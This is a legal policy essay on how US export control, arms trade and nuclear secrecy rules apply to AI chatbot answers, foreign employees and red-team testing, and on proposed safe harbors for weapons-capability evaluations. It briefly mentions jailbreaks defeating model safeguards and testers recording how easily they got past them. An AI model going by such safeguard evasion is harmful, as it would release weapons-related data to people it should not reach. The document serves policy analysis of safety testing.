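# Voluntary safe harbors for AI developers under national security information rules

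## Controlled information and the meaning of a safe harbor

United States law restricts who may receive certain technical information about weapons and civilian technology with military uses. Officials wrote these rules for shipments, blueprints and conversations between engineers. They are hard to apply to a large AI model, which can give restricted information to a user its developer has never met. One proposed remedy is a voluntary safe harbor, a rule that protects a developer from some or all enforcement if the developer looks for this problem, reports what it finds and fixes it.

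Suppose an engineer abroad asks a US company's chatbot for the design of a component in a military radar, and the chatbot provides it. The answer may be an export of controlled information, even though no physical goods were shipped and probably no employee of the company read the exchange. Controlled information is information whose release US law restricts under the export control statutes, the Atomic Energy Act or the classification rules.

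The Law Reform Institute, a US legal policy group, questioned models from four leading American developers with help from an expert who used to classify military items for the State Department. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, every model produced information that would likely count as controlled military data in at least one category of weapon, and the testers used no tricks to get around safeguards. The test is only a proof of concept. The testers built nothing to see whether the designs worked, and they keep the categories secret (for good reason), so outsiders can't easily check the classification.

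### Three bodies of law

Which rules apply to the radar answer depends on its content.

- The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.
- The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover "defense articles", the equipment on the US Munitions List, and information about them. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers them under the Arms Export Control Act.
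- The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers nuclear weapons information, which it calls Restricted Data. The Energy Department has the main role here. Separate classification rules cover other government secrets.

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, excludes whatever the State Department, the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exclusively. So the ITAR govern the answer if the radar component falls under the Munitions List, and the EAR govern it if the component is an ordinary electronic part with some military use.

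The EAR uses the term "technology" for controlled know-how, which is roughly information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of proprietary information on how to produce Nipah virus or ricin. Information on biological agents designed or modified for military purposes falls under the ITAR instead.

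The ITAR's term for controlled information is "technical data". In eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, *§ 120.33 Technical data* says the term covers information required to design, develop, make, assemble, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defense article. It also covers classified information about defense articles, information under an invention secrecy order, and software directly related to defense articles. It excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools, basic marketing information, and general descriptions of a system. A chatbot can therefore explain how radar works without providing technical data, but it probably would be providing it if it gave the tolerances and materials for a particular military component.

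Neither definition turns on who or what produced the information. Just Security's article draws the natural conclusion that text from a model can qualify as readily as text from an engineer. (Whether the developer is then the exporter is a further question; the article calls that the most defensible reading, at least where one company both builds and runs the model.)

### Exports and deemed exports

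Under the EAR, an export is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. The radar answer was an export because it went to a user abroad. The EAR also count the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. Letting a foreign colleague read a screen is enough, and so is a conversation. If the engineer in the example had been in Boston on a student visa, the release would have been a deemed export to the engineer's home country.

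The ITAR have the same rule but apply it to more countries. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the EAR treat a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR treat it as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A release to a researcher who gave up Iranian citizenship and became Canadian is therefore an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and Iran under the ITAR. This difference matters a good deal for an AI company with an international staff.

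US persons include permanent residents as well as citizens, and a transfer between two of them inside the country is not an export under either regime. The same chatbot answer could therefore be lawful for one user and unlawful for another, and the chatbot usually has no reliable way to tell them apart.

Not every export needs a license. BIS warns that "subject to the EAR" means only that the regulations apply; whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. Bloomfield and colleagues note that exporters can send certain biological technology without a license to members of the Australia Group, 43 mostly Western-allied members that coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR are stricter and require authorization for nearly any export of technical data, with narrow exemptions.

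### Why "it was on the internet" is only a partial answer

Both export regimes exclude information that is already public from control, but they define "public" differently. Under the EAR, unclassified technology is "published" once it is available to the public with no restriction on sharing it further, and posting it on a website open to everyone is enough. The ITAR instead lists the channels that place information in the "public domain". Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the list, which includes bookstores, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries and patents. According to University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source*, anyone free of a contractual or similar restriction can make EAR information public, but ITAR information becomes public only through the listed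 channels or with the State Department's explicit authorization.

These exclusions probably resolve much of the problem, because models learn largely from public text and an answer that repeats an open web page is hard to call controlled under the EAR. Just Security's article argues that the exclusions still leave a gap, because a model can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, and a reply to one user is not itself publication to the world. The second point seems well supported by the regulatory text. The first is a question of fact that would have to be settled for each answer by searching the literature.

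The EAR exclude the results of "fundamental research", meaning research that the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions on. Once a company decides to keep such results restricted or proprietary, the exclusion no longer applies, and any controlled technology in them comes under the EAR. A developer that finds its model can describe a dangerous process, and prudently keeps the finding confidential, therefore loses the easiest basis for excluding it from the regulations.

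Publication also doesn't protect a company that knowingly helps a weapons program. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes two further sets of EAR rules. "Catch-all" controls forbid unlicensed exports of even unlisted items when the exporter knows they will go into missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. "US person" controls forbid Americans and American companies from supporting such weapons anywhere, even with open-source or published material. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the activity will contribute to such weapons, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no excuse. Both sets of rules cover a wide range of material but require knowledge, which an ordinary civil violation does not.

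### Liability without fault, and what it costs

BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the EAR, begins its list of violations with a ban on any action contrary to the regulations. One other entry on the list requires "knowledge" of a violation and another requires "intent to evade", but this ban applies whatever the violator knew or intended, which lawyers call strict liability. A company can therefore owe a civil penalty for a release that it neither intended nor noticed. Good faith affects the size of the penalty, not whether there was a violation.

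Criminal liability also requires the government to show that the defendant acted "willfully", which courts generally read as knowing that the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. The developer in the radar example faces little risk of prosecution if the answer surprised it, but the risk would be greater if its own testers had found the answer a month earlier and it had released the model anyway. Testing for the problem therefore creates evidence of knowledge, which is a large part of why people propose a safe harbor.

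The maximum civil penalty under the EAR is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (Goetz, 2025) lists the first figure, which is the statute's original $300,000 adjusted for inflation. For most ITAR violations, the Department of State (2025) set the maximum at $1,271,078 or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater. Goetz also lists $127,973 for violations of the Energy Department's Part 810 rules, which control assistance with unclassified nuclear technology.

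These 2025 amounts still apply in 2026. Agencies normally raise them each January, but the 2025 government shutdown left the Bureau of Labor Statistics without the October price data used in the formula. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, therefore told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts.

For a chatbot, the fixed sum will almost always set the maximum penalty per violation, since twice the value of a monthly subscription is trivial. The number of violations matters far more. If BIS treated each controlled answer as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for a hundred answers would be about $37 million under the EAR. The equivalent under the ITAR would be about $127 million. BIS can also bar a company from exporting at all, which could hurt a business with customers worldwide more than the fine.

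The Export Control Reform Act sets maximum criminal penalties of a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison, according to govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The Arms Export Control Act sets the same maximums for willful ITAR violations.

### Restricted Data and the Progressive case

Under the ordinary classification system, information is unclassified until an official classifies it. Executive Order 13526, which governs this system, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A design that a private model generates from public sources would normally fall outside the order.

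Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* takes its title from the doctrine that certain nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data, is classified from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it or how. No official needs to mark it as classified. On this view, a physicist who derives a bomb design at home with no access to secrets has produced Restricted Data, and by the same logic so has a chatbot that derives one. The doctrine has no exclusion for material assembled from public sources, and unlike the export rules, it doesn't permit disclosure just because the recipient is a US citizen.

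The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do either. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment for the intentional offense and ten years for the "reason to believe" offense. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is about to violate the Act, so the government can act before a release.

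It did that in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The journalist Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and written an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government conceded that much of the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger was in the "exposition of certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". With some apprehension, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication.

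Zhang and Henderson rely heavily on the obvious parallel with a model that synthesizes public text. They think there is "a high chance" of liability under the Act for a model's nuclear output, even when the sources are public. They also read Judge Warren as inferring "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the information, which would make the mental element easy to prove against a developer that has warned publicly about nuclear risks.

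The case supports a narrower conclusion, that one federal trial court would apply the Act to a private person's synthesis of public material and would stop publication while the lawsuit went on. But a preliminary injunction rests on a provisional view of the merits. The government dropped the case later in 1979, after another newspaper printed similar information, and the appeals court never ruled on the merits. Nobody went to prison or paid a fine. So the decision binds no other court. It leaves open whether the born-secret doctrine survives a full First Amendment challenge, what a prosecutor would have to prove about intent, and who "communicates" when a machine writes the text. A cautious developer would still treat the doctrine as enforceable, since an injunction alone could halt a product.

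### Four protections under one name

People use "safe harbor" to mean at least four different protections, which differ in what the developer gets and who has the power to grant it.

| Protection | What the developer gets | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission in advance | The release is lawful, so there is no violation | BIS under the EAR; DDTC under the ITAR; the Energy Department for Restricted Data; Congress for all of them |
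| Immunity after a report | A violation occurred, but the government gives up its case | Each agency for its own civil cases; the Justice Department for prosecutions; Congress for both |
| Reduced penalty | The case proceeds and the sanction shrinks | The agency in a civil case; prosecutors and the sentencing judge in a criminal one |
| Defense in court | The developer wins if it proves that it met set conditions | Congress, with judges deciding whether the facts fit |

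Bloomfield and colleagues use "safe harbor" to mean permission in advance. They want a license exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR, so that approved organizations could test models with foreign specialists without applying for a license each time.

The EAR already have a few rules of this type. Sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the sender uses end-to-end encryption that meets a set standard and does not intentionally store the data in certain listed countries. Under another rule, putting encryption software online where foreigners can reach it counts as an export unless the provider takes adequate precautions. For some products, BIS specifies what these must include: checking the requester's internet address for signs of a foreign government, giving notice of the export rules, and getting an acknowledgment. This second rule is the more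 interesting precedent for AI, because the provider's protection depends on its precautions and not on a guarantee that nothing leaks. But encryption software is an easier case, because its provider knows what is in the file, while a chatbot's developer doesn't know in advance what the next answer will contain.

The EAR's current disclosure policy does not give a company immunity for reporting its own violations. BIS encourages such reports and counts them in the company's favor, but any reduction in the penalty is discretionary. Under the regulation's express terms, a report does not prevent BIS from referring the matter to the Justice Department and creates no rights enforceable in court. BIS could promise more in its own civil cases, since the statute provides that the Secretary of Commerce "may" impose civil penalties, but it could not promise that the Justice Department would not prosecute.

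A defense in court is the least comfortable of the four for a developer, which would have to go through a lawsuit to use it. But a defense that Congress writes into a statute would survive a change of administration, while an agency can withdraw a policy much more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

Jurisdiction complicates all four, because a BIS determination that the EAR cover an item affects only EAR requirements, not other agencies' rules. The developer in the radar example could have a complete written assurance from BIS and still face State Department action over the same answer if DDTC decided that the component belonged on the Munitions List.

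## How a developer can break the rules by releasing or testing a model

A developer can make an unlicensed export without sending anyone a file. Its released model can disclose controlled information to a foreign user, and an unreleased version can disclose it to a foreign employee. People testing the model can pass controlled information to a foreign colleague in their prompts and reports. The legal questions differ between these routes, mostly because a developer knows who its employees and testers are but usually not who its users are.

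### An answer to a foreign user

Take again the engineer abroad who asks a chatbot for the design of a radar component. The developer has broken the rules only if all of the following are true:

1. The answer contains what the EAR call technology or the ITAR call technical data.
2. None of the exclusions for public information covers it.
3. The developer has released it to a foreign person. Todd, Chandler and MacCallum quote the EAR's 2016 definition of "release", which includes oral or written exchanges of technology with a foreign person. A chat is easy to read as a written exchange.
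4. The transfer needs a license and nobody has one.
5. The developer, and not the user, is responsible for the export.

In the Law Reform Institute's test, every model produced likely technical data in at least one category of the Munitions List. This is evidence on whether models produce controlled information at all, but a model would meet that threshold whether it produced such data in one category or in all of them. The testers' account in Just Security doesn't give the number of questions or the share of answers that failed. The test covered only the ITAR, so it provides little direct evidence about the EAR. The testers also didn't check whether the designs work, which may matter legally as well as practically, since it's doubtful that a design that doesn't work is information "required" to make the item. Finally, the results depend on the judgment of the testers' expert, but DDTC decides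 what the ITAR cover.

The use of plain questions, by contrast, suggests that the test understates the problem. A determined adversary would use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, and the testers cite research in which professional attackers got past such defenses more than 70 percent of the time. The test is good evidence that the problem exists, but it does not reliably measure how large the problem is.

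### Whether the developer is the exporter

Whoever is responsible for an export is liable for it. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States who has the authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The ITAR do not define the term, but use it for the person who controls and carries out the export.

Writing in Just Security, the Law Reform Institute argues that the exporter of a chatbot's answer is the company that built and runs the chatbot. It reasons that the foreign user can't be the exporter, because that user receives the information. It adds that the developer controls what leaves the country, though imperfectly, by deciding whether to add safeguards, screen users or restrict access. If a user tricks the model with a jailbreak, the developer would not automatically escape liability, because civil liability doesn't depend on fault.

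The elimination argument is inconclusive, because ruling out the user as the exporter doesn't establish that the developer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) gave an advisory opinion, a written answer to one party's question, about companies that rent out computing power over the internet. A foreign customer might use the rented machines to produce controlled data and then take the data abroad. BIS reasoned that the customer gets the primary benefit of that transfer but can't be the exporter because the customer isn't in the United States. It then concluded that the provider isn't the exporter either, unless it acts as the customer's agent.

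The control argument is stronger, because the 2009 opinion rested on facts very different from those of a chatbot. The company that requested the opinion told BIS that customers ran programs on their own data and that the provider couldn't see which application a customer was running. A chatbot's developer trained the application and can usually log and filter what it produces. BIS warned that any departure from the stated facts might change the result. It also said that a provider could be sending technology subject to the EAR if it gave users non-public instructions or consulting on how to use the service. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* concludes that a provider may make a deemed export if it gives a foreign national technical data or assistance along with a pure cloud service.

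The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to the subject in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned customers who run software on a US server without downloading it. BIS answered that this involves no export of software. It described the foreign user as the one who "causes its processed data to be transmitted back", which helps a developer. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context" and didn't say who the exporter would be.

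A developer could also argue that the user makes the output, since the model produced nothing about radar until somebody asked. This argument is fairly persuasive when the user supplies the substance, for instance by uploading a drawing for the model to convert to another format, but much less so when the user types one line and the model supplies the design. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2011), an older set of BIS questions and answers, includes a close human parallel in which the person who gives the advice, not the client who requests it, may need a license. A US professor asks whether advising a foreign company on how to make submicron devices requires a license. BIS replies that it quite possibly does, because applying knowledge abroad that the professor acquired in the United States is an export of that knowledge.

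The better reading, then, is that the developer exports an answer when its model supplied the technical content, and is more like a cloud provider when the user supplied it. This reading relies on an analogy to opinions about other technologies, and BIS could reasonably disagree. The analogy also covers only one of the regimes. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) noted that BIS was the only one of three export agencies to have formally addressed cloud computing, and that its opinions covered a limited range of scenarios.

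Little official material on model outputs exists to check these analogies against. When the Law Reform Institute wrote its article, neither BIS nor DDTC had issued authoritative guidance on outputs. Neither the article nor Bloomfield and colleagues cite any enforcement action over a model's answer, and Bloomfield and colleagues were still asking for guidance on safety tests in December 2025. BIS guidance on AI and the catch-all controls deals with matters such as selling advanced chips to a foreign data center when the seller knows that a weapons program will benefit. In June 2026 BIS did treat remote access to two Anthropic models as a controlled release, contrary to what Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as Commerce's consistent position on cloud software. But that order restricted access to the models themselves, and it doesn't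 settle who exports a particular answer.

### When public facts add up to controlled information

A developer that counts as the exporter still has a complete defense if the model's answer is public information. It is harder to say whether that defense covers an answer the model assembled from public pieces.

Suppose a journal article names the material used in the radar component, a patent shows its shape, and an old manual gives its operating temperature. A model combines the three and calculates the tolerance that the part needs. Each source is public, but none contains the tolerance. If an engineer needs that number to make the part, it meets the definition of controlled information. The exclusion in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* covers technology that somebody has already made available to the public, and nobody has done that with the tolerance.

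The developer's strongest authority is another answer in the 2011 Code of Federal Regulations supplement. BIS said there that even when a service charges a substantial fee to find published information and organize it in a useful way, the information stays outside the EAR if it is also in a public library or has been published in any way. Selecting and arranging public facts therefore doesn't by itself make them controlled. A chatbot that collects ten published tolerances into a table is much like such a service, but if it goes on to work out an eleventh, it is more like the consulting professor.

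This distinction is reasonable, but a developer would struggle to apply it. It often can't tell whether its model recalled a number or worked it out. The Law Reform Institute quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing such models as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database", and the more accurate that description is, the less the library comparison helps. (The comparison also comes from an old edition of the rules, and BIS called its answers illustrative.)

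The ITAR's list of public channels leaves some doubt about whether material on the web counts as public. University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* includes websites without access controls, but the Law Reform Institute warns that some of the material models learn from may not qualify. Because models learn so much from the web, this disagreement could affect a large share of their answers about military equipment.

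Even under the EAR, posting information openly does not always free it from control. The current rule still controls computer files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, when someone has posted them online in a form ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. If a model reproduced such a file for a foreign user, its developer couldn't rely on the file's being available for anyone to download.

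For nuclear weapons, the distinction between arranging facts and adding to them may not protect a developer. Zhang and Henderson describe how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. They say the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute under the Atomic Energy Act. Phillips had wanted to show how easy the task was. If he was right, a model with the abilities of a physics undergraduate could produce Restricted Data even if its training material contained no secrets.

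### The developer's three poor choices

The Law Reform Institute describes a trilemma for developers, who can try to classify each answer, block whole subject areas, or release the model and accept the risk.

An expert usually needs hours to classify a single piece of technical information, but a chatbot has only seconds. The chatbot would also need to know the user's nationality and location, which users can misstate. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, when BIS ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two models in June 2026, the company couldn't sort its users by national origin in real time and withdrew the models from everyone.

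Blocking whole fields would avoid the classification problem, but it would make a model useless to many engineers and students with lawful questions, because the EAR and ITAR together span aerospace, advanced manufacturing and many emerging technologies. Blocking might also protect little, since foreign users could turn to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which work without comparable restrictions. The EAR let BIS loosen controls on items available from foreign sources, but BIS decides this item by item, and Congress and the agency did not design the procedure for models that can produce new controlled information in many fields at once.

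That leaves releasing the model and accepting the risk, which is cheap for as long as no agency brings a case.

The trilemma is slightly overstated, since a developer can make different choices in different fields. It can refuse questions about enhancing pathogens, put extra filters on missile guidance, and accept the risk for machine tools. Developers already filter dangerous requests, but those filters screen for harm rather than export classification. They can miss a harmless-looking coding question that elicits controlled data, or flag an alarming question whose answer is widely published.

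The Law Reform Institute recommends that agencies set stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, reasoning that nobody is likely to achieve zero failures. But a developer can't loosen the expectations for itself, because under strict liability a company that blocks 99 controlled answers out of 100 is still liable for the one it misses.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights (its numerical parameters), anyone can download and run the model. The developer then doesn't send the answers and can't filter or log them, so most of the argument based on its control no longer applies. The legal question becomes whether publishing the weights was itself an unlawful release.

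The EAR are fairly favorable to open release, because unclassified technology or software posted on an open website generally counts as published. The ITAR are less favorable. NNSA's *Best Management Practices for Releasing ITAR Technology into the Public Domain*, from the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons program, tells Energy Department staff that releasing technology related to Munitions List items requires approval. If a model's weights counted as technical data (an unsettled question), posting them would not by itself free them from control.

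Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open model's weights might themselves be Restricted Data if people can retrieve nuclear weapons information from them. With a closed model, they think only the outputs might be, since the developer can still filter them. They want the government to set thresholds for open models first, because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

### An answer to a foreign employee

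A developer can also make an unlicensed export without releasing anything to the public. Suppose a Canadian engineer in the company's San Francisco office is testing an unreleased model and asks about the radar component. If the engineer reads an answer that contains controlled information, the company may have made a deemed export to Canada.

The dispute over who counts as the exporter is less of an obstacle here. The company employs the engineer, runs the model and granted the access, so it looks very little like a provider renting out machines to strangers. The content may also be more harmful, because unreleased models often lack the safeguards that the developer adds later and may be more capable than any public model. The Law Reform Institute notes that foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the US AI workforce in key technical fields.

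The exclusion for fundamental research is unlikely to help a company that keeps the right to withhold its results. In the 2011 supplement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a scientist at a company's laser laboratory who wants to discuss results with a visiting colleague from Vietnam before the company has reviewed them for publication. BIS answers that the scientist probably needs a license, unless the review only protects patents and proprietary information that the company supplied. BIS also states in a note to the rule that the exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology released to a researcher for use in the research.

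A developer may also break the rules by letting foreign employees review users' conversations. A January 2011 BIS opinion, one of three on cloud services listed by DeButts (2014), dealt with a provider's foreign staff. As interpreted in National Law Review, it means that a provider that isn't the exporter makes no deemed export even if a foreign national monitors technology that a user generated. Not all export lawyers considered this settled. Burns (2011), in *Once More Unto the Breach*, described BIS's second attempt at cloud computing as another battle with "no clear victor". The opinion also helps an AI developer only with material that the user supplied. If the model supplied the radar design, a foreign employee who reads the log may be receiving a second release of it. A company that logs conversations to catch violations could therefore cause more of them unless it limits who reads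 the logs.

Companies can manage foreign employees' access with an established tool called a technology control plan. For an AI developer, the plan would include logs of internal model use, personnel screening, digital and physical security, training and regular audits. Universities, national laboratories and defense contractors already use such plans, and the Law Reform Institute thinks they can substantially reduce the risk without excluding foreign staff. That seems mostly right, but the usual plan keeps particular people from seeing known documents, and nobody knows in advance what a new model will produce. The company would probably have to restrict who may ask an unguarded model about weapons at all, which would limit who can test it.

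### Test material for a foreign evaluator

Developers test models for weapons capability before release, and this work involves a lot of controlled information even when no user is involved. Bloomfield and colleagues describe these tests for biological weapons. Specialists write short-answer questions about weapons, give the model long tasks such as designing a pathogen sequence with a matching laboratory protocol, and hold extended conversations with it to see whether it would make an attacker more skillful. They record what the model got right and how easily they got past its safeguards.

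Each stage can involve an export. A question on ricin synthesis may contain controlled information before the model replies, because the evaluator has to write down what a correct answer looks like to grade the reply. The model's reply may contain more. The report then collects the most dangerous answers in one place, and the engineers who repair the safeguards need to see them.

The people who test models are often foreign. Developers use outside firms such as Deloitte and Nemesys Insights, and government partners such as the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). Bloomfield and colleagues describe a US tester in Washington who sends results to a British colleague in Palo Alto. If the results are controlled, sending them is a deemed export to the United Kingdom.

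The developer's next step depends on which regime covers the results. Material on producing ricin may fall under the EAR, and the British colleague may be able to receive it without a license because the United Kingdom is in the Australia Group. Material on weaponizing anthrax may fall under the ITAR. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents, so the developer would need DDTC's authorization to send it to the same colleague. One round of testing could therefore require several authorizations from two agencies for different members of one team.

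### How the rules discourage tests for weapons capability

An authorization can take a month or more, but competition pushes developers to finish their evaluations within weeks. A developer that needs a foreign specialist can delay its release, use only US citizens, or go ahead and risk a penalty. It can also test less. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this the worst outcome, since rules against the spread of biological weapons would then make a dangerous model more likely to reach the public untested.

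US testers are also subject to the EAR's "US person" controls, which now cover any support that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. (When BIS wrote its 2009 cloud opinion, the restriction covered only work that the person knew would "directly assist" such weapons.) A tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might wonder whether this counts. Bloomfield and colleagues think it shouldn't, because testing a model is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. That is surely the sensible reading, but they wanted BIS to confirm it because an individual researcher could go to prison for a violation.

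The same laws also give developers a reason to test. If a company is liable for controlled information that its released model gives to foreigners, it should want to find out what the model can produce. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this and want agencies to strengthen that incentive while making testing easier.

Which incentive is stronger probably depends on what the government can detect. When a foreign user gets a weapon design from a public chatbot, investigators could find little evidence of it on their own, but a testing program leaves emails, reports and a list of the people who received them. A developer concerned only with its legal exposure could decide that careful testing is riskier than not knowing what its model can do.

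There is little evidence that this happens in practice. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI runs such tests, so its testimony is useful, but it was also asking for looser rules. Bloomfield and colleagues don't identify a test that any company cancelled or cut back. Two of the three authors also lead the Law Reform Institute, so their article and the one in Just Security aren't independent of each other.

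The rules haven't stopped testing altogether. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their models frequently exceeded human experts in biological knowledge, which they could hardly have known without testing. If the rules do harm, it is more likely by limiting who takes part in testing and how far they push the model. Outsiders would find this hard to see, because a company can publish a full set of results from a team that lacked the right specialist. OpenAI tried to address this problem by requesting general authorizations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing, so that companies wouldn't need an individual license each time.

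## Permission in advance for safety testing

A developer that tests a model for weapons capability needs legal protection to elicit controlled information from the model, record it, and share it with the people who evaluate or address the results. Permission in advance makes these acts lawful, so there is no violation to report or excuse afterwards. Under the export rules, sharing causes most of the legal problems, since an American who reads the information alone in a US office has not exported it.

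### What a developer can use today

To get an individual license, the standard form of permission, a company tells BIS or DDTC what it wants to release, to whom and why. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that the wait is a month or more. Both agencies also issue multiyear authorizations, which let a company make repeated transfers to named foreign parties without a new license each time. A developer that applied early could probably cover its regular staff and usual contractors this way, which weakens the complaint that licensing is too slow for testing.

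The complaint still has some merit, because it's hard to describe a test in advance. If the developer recruits a specialist in the final week, that person won't be among the named parties. DDTC's authorizations also cover "specified technical data", and nobody can fully specify what an untested model will produce. The developer could instead request authorization for whole subjects, such as everything about militarized toxins, but an agency would have good reason to hesitate over such a broad request.

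Some releases need no application. The EAR lets developers share certain biological technology with Australia Group members without a license, which already covers many British and Canadian testers. License Exception GOV also lets exporters send controlled technology to a foreign government agency that is working with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefense. A developer might use it to share results with the UK's AI Security Institute. But the technology must be for that government's official use, and a test before a product launch also serves a commercial purpose. A private British testing firm couldn't use the exception.

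### Six instruments compared

| Instrument | Speed | Legal certainty | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual license | A month or more each time | High, for the named recipient and information | The agency can revoke it, but this affects one company |
| Multiyear authorization | A month or more at first, then immediate | High, for the listed parties and information | As for a license |
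| License exception or exemption | Often slow to create, then immediate | High if the company meets the conditions, which it judges at its own risk | The agency must change the regulation, which BIS can do overnight |
| Agency guidance | Potentially weeks | Moderate, since it interprets a rule without changing it | Easy |
| Non-enforcement policy | Immediate once announced | Low, since the conduct stays unlawful | Very easy |
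| Statute | Slowest | Highest, and it can bind every agency | Only Congress can repeal it |

The closest working model is the ITAR exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Trade with UK and Australia to Be Liberalized* describes the original proposal, which would let authorized users in the three countries exchange defense articles and services without a license, except for items on an excluded technology list. DDTC issued an interim version in August 2024 and, according to DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026), a final one on December 30, 2025. An exemption for AI testing could also combine authorized users with an excluded technology list. But Bloomfield and colleagues, writing four weeks before the final rule, noted that the exemptions for close allies left out controlled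 information about biological agents, which these testers need to share.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can move much faster. Its recent rule on advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, the day it was published, with the comment period to follow. BIS could create a testing exception in the same way, but it could also remove one just as quickly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists two license exceptions that the rule deleted, including one called Artificial Intelligence Authorization.

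Both exceptions were part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licenses worldwide for advanced chips and controlled the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule is also an example of non-enforcement. BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) found the text still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later. For 18 months, exporters relied on an announcement that contradicted the regulation.

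They also had to work out which requirements the announcement covered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS was still enforcing an older license requirement for chips going to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, because that requirement predated the abandoned rule. Similarly, a non-enforcement policy wouldn't protect a safety tester if the test involved a second rule that the policy didn't mention. A later administration could also take enforcement action over releases made while the policy was in force, although the company would have a strong argument that it had relied on the policy.

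Guidance can be just as provisional. In May 2026 BIS told legitimate data center operators that they could keep using and servicing their advanced chips, but only "pending further notice". Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS gave no timeline for further guidance. Such an assurance would be enough for a developer with a test next week, but less reassuring to one deciding whether to build a permanent testing team around foreign specialists.

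An agency can also give permission by letter to a single company. The June 2026 order barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from accessing two of its models. Within two weeks, a second letter exempted those employees for one of the models, Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown. Neither letter appeared in the Federal Register, National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports. Another developer couldn't have relied on the exemption or easily learned its terms.

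### The Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel proposal

Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and DDTC to combine two of these instruments. The agencies would first issue guidance, which they could do quickly, and then write a license exception and a matching ITAR exemption.

The guidance would do four things:

- confirm that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve US national security;
- explain which licenses suit them, including the longer-term ones;
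- set up expedited review with guaranteed response times;
- confirm that such evaluations need no license under the EAR's "US person" controls.

The last item has to be separate, because an exception for exports wouldn't lift the ban on supporting weapons programs.

The exception and exemption would let approved organizations test models with foreign specialists without a license for each case. They would also cover mitigations, the fixes made after a test. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, but the agencies would still have to work out some details of each.

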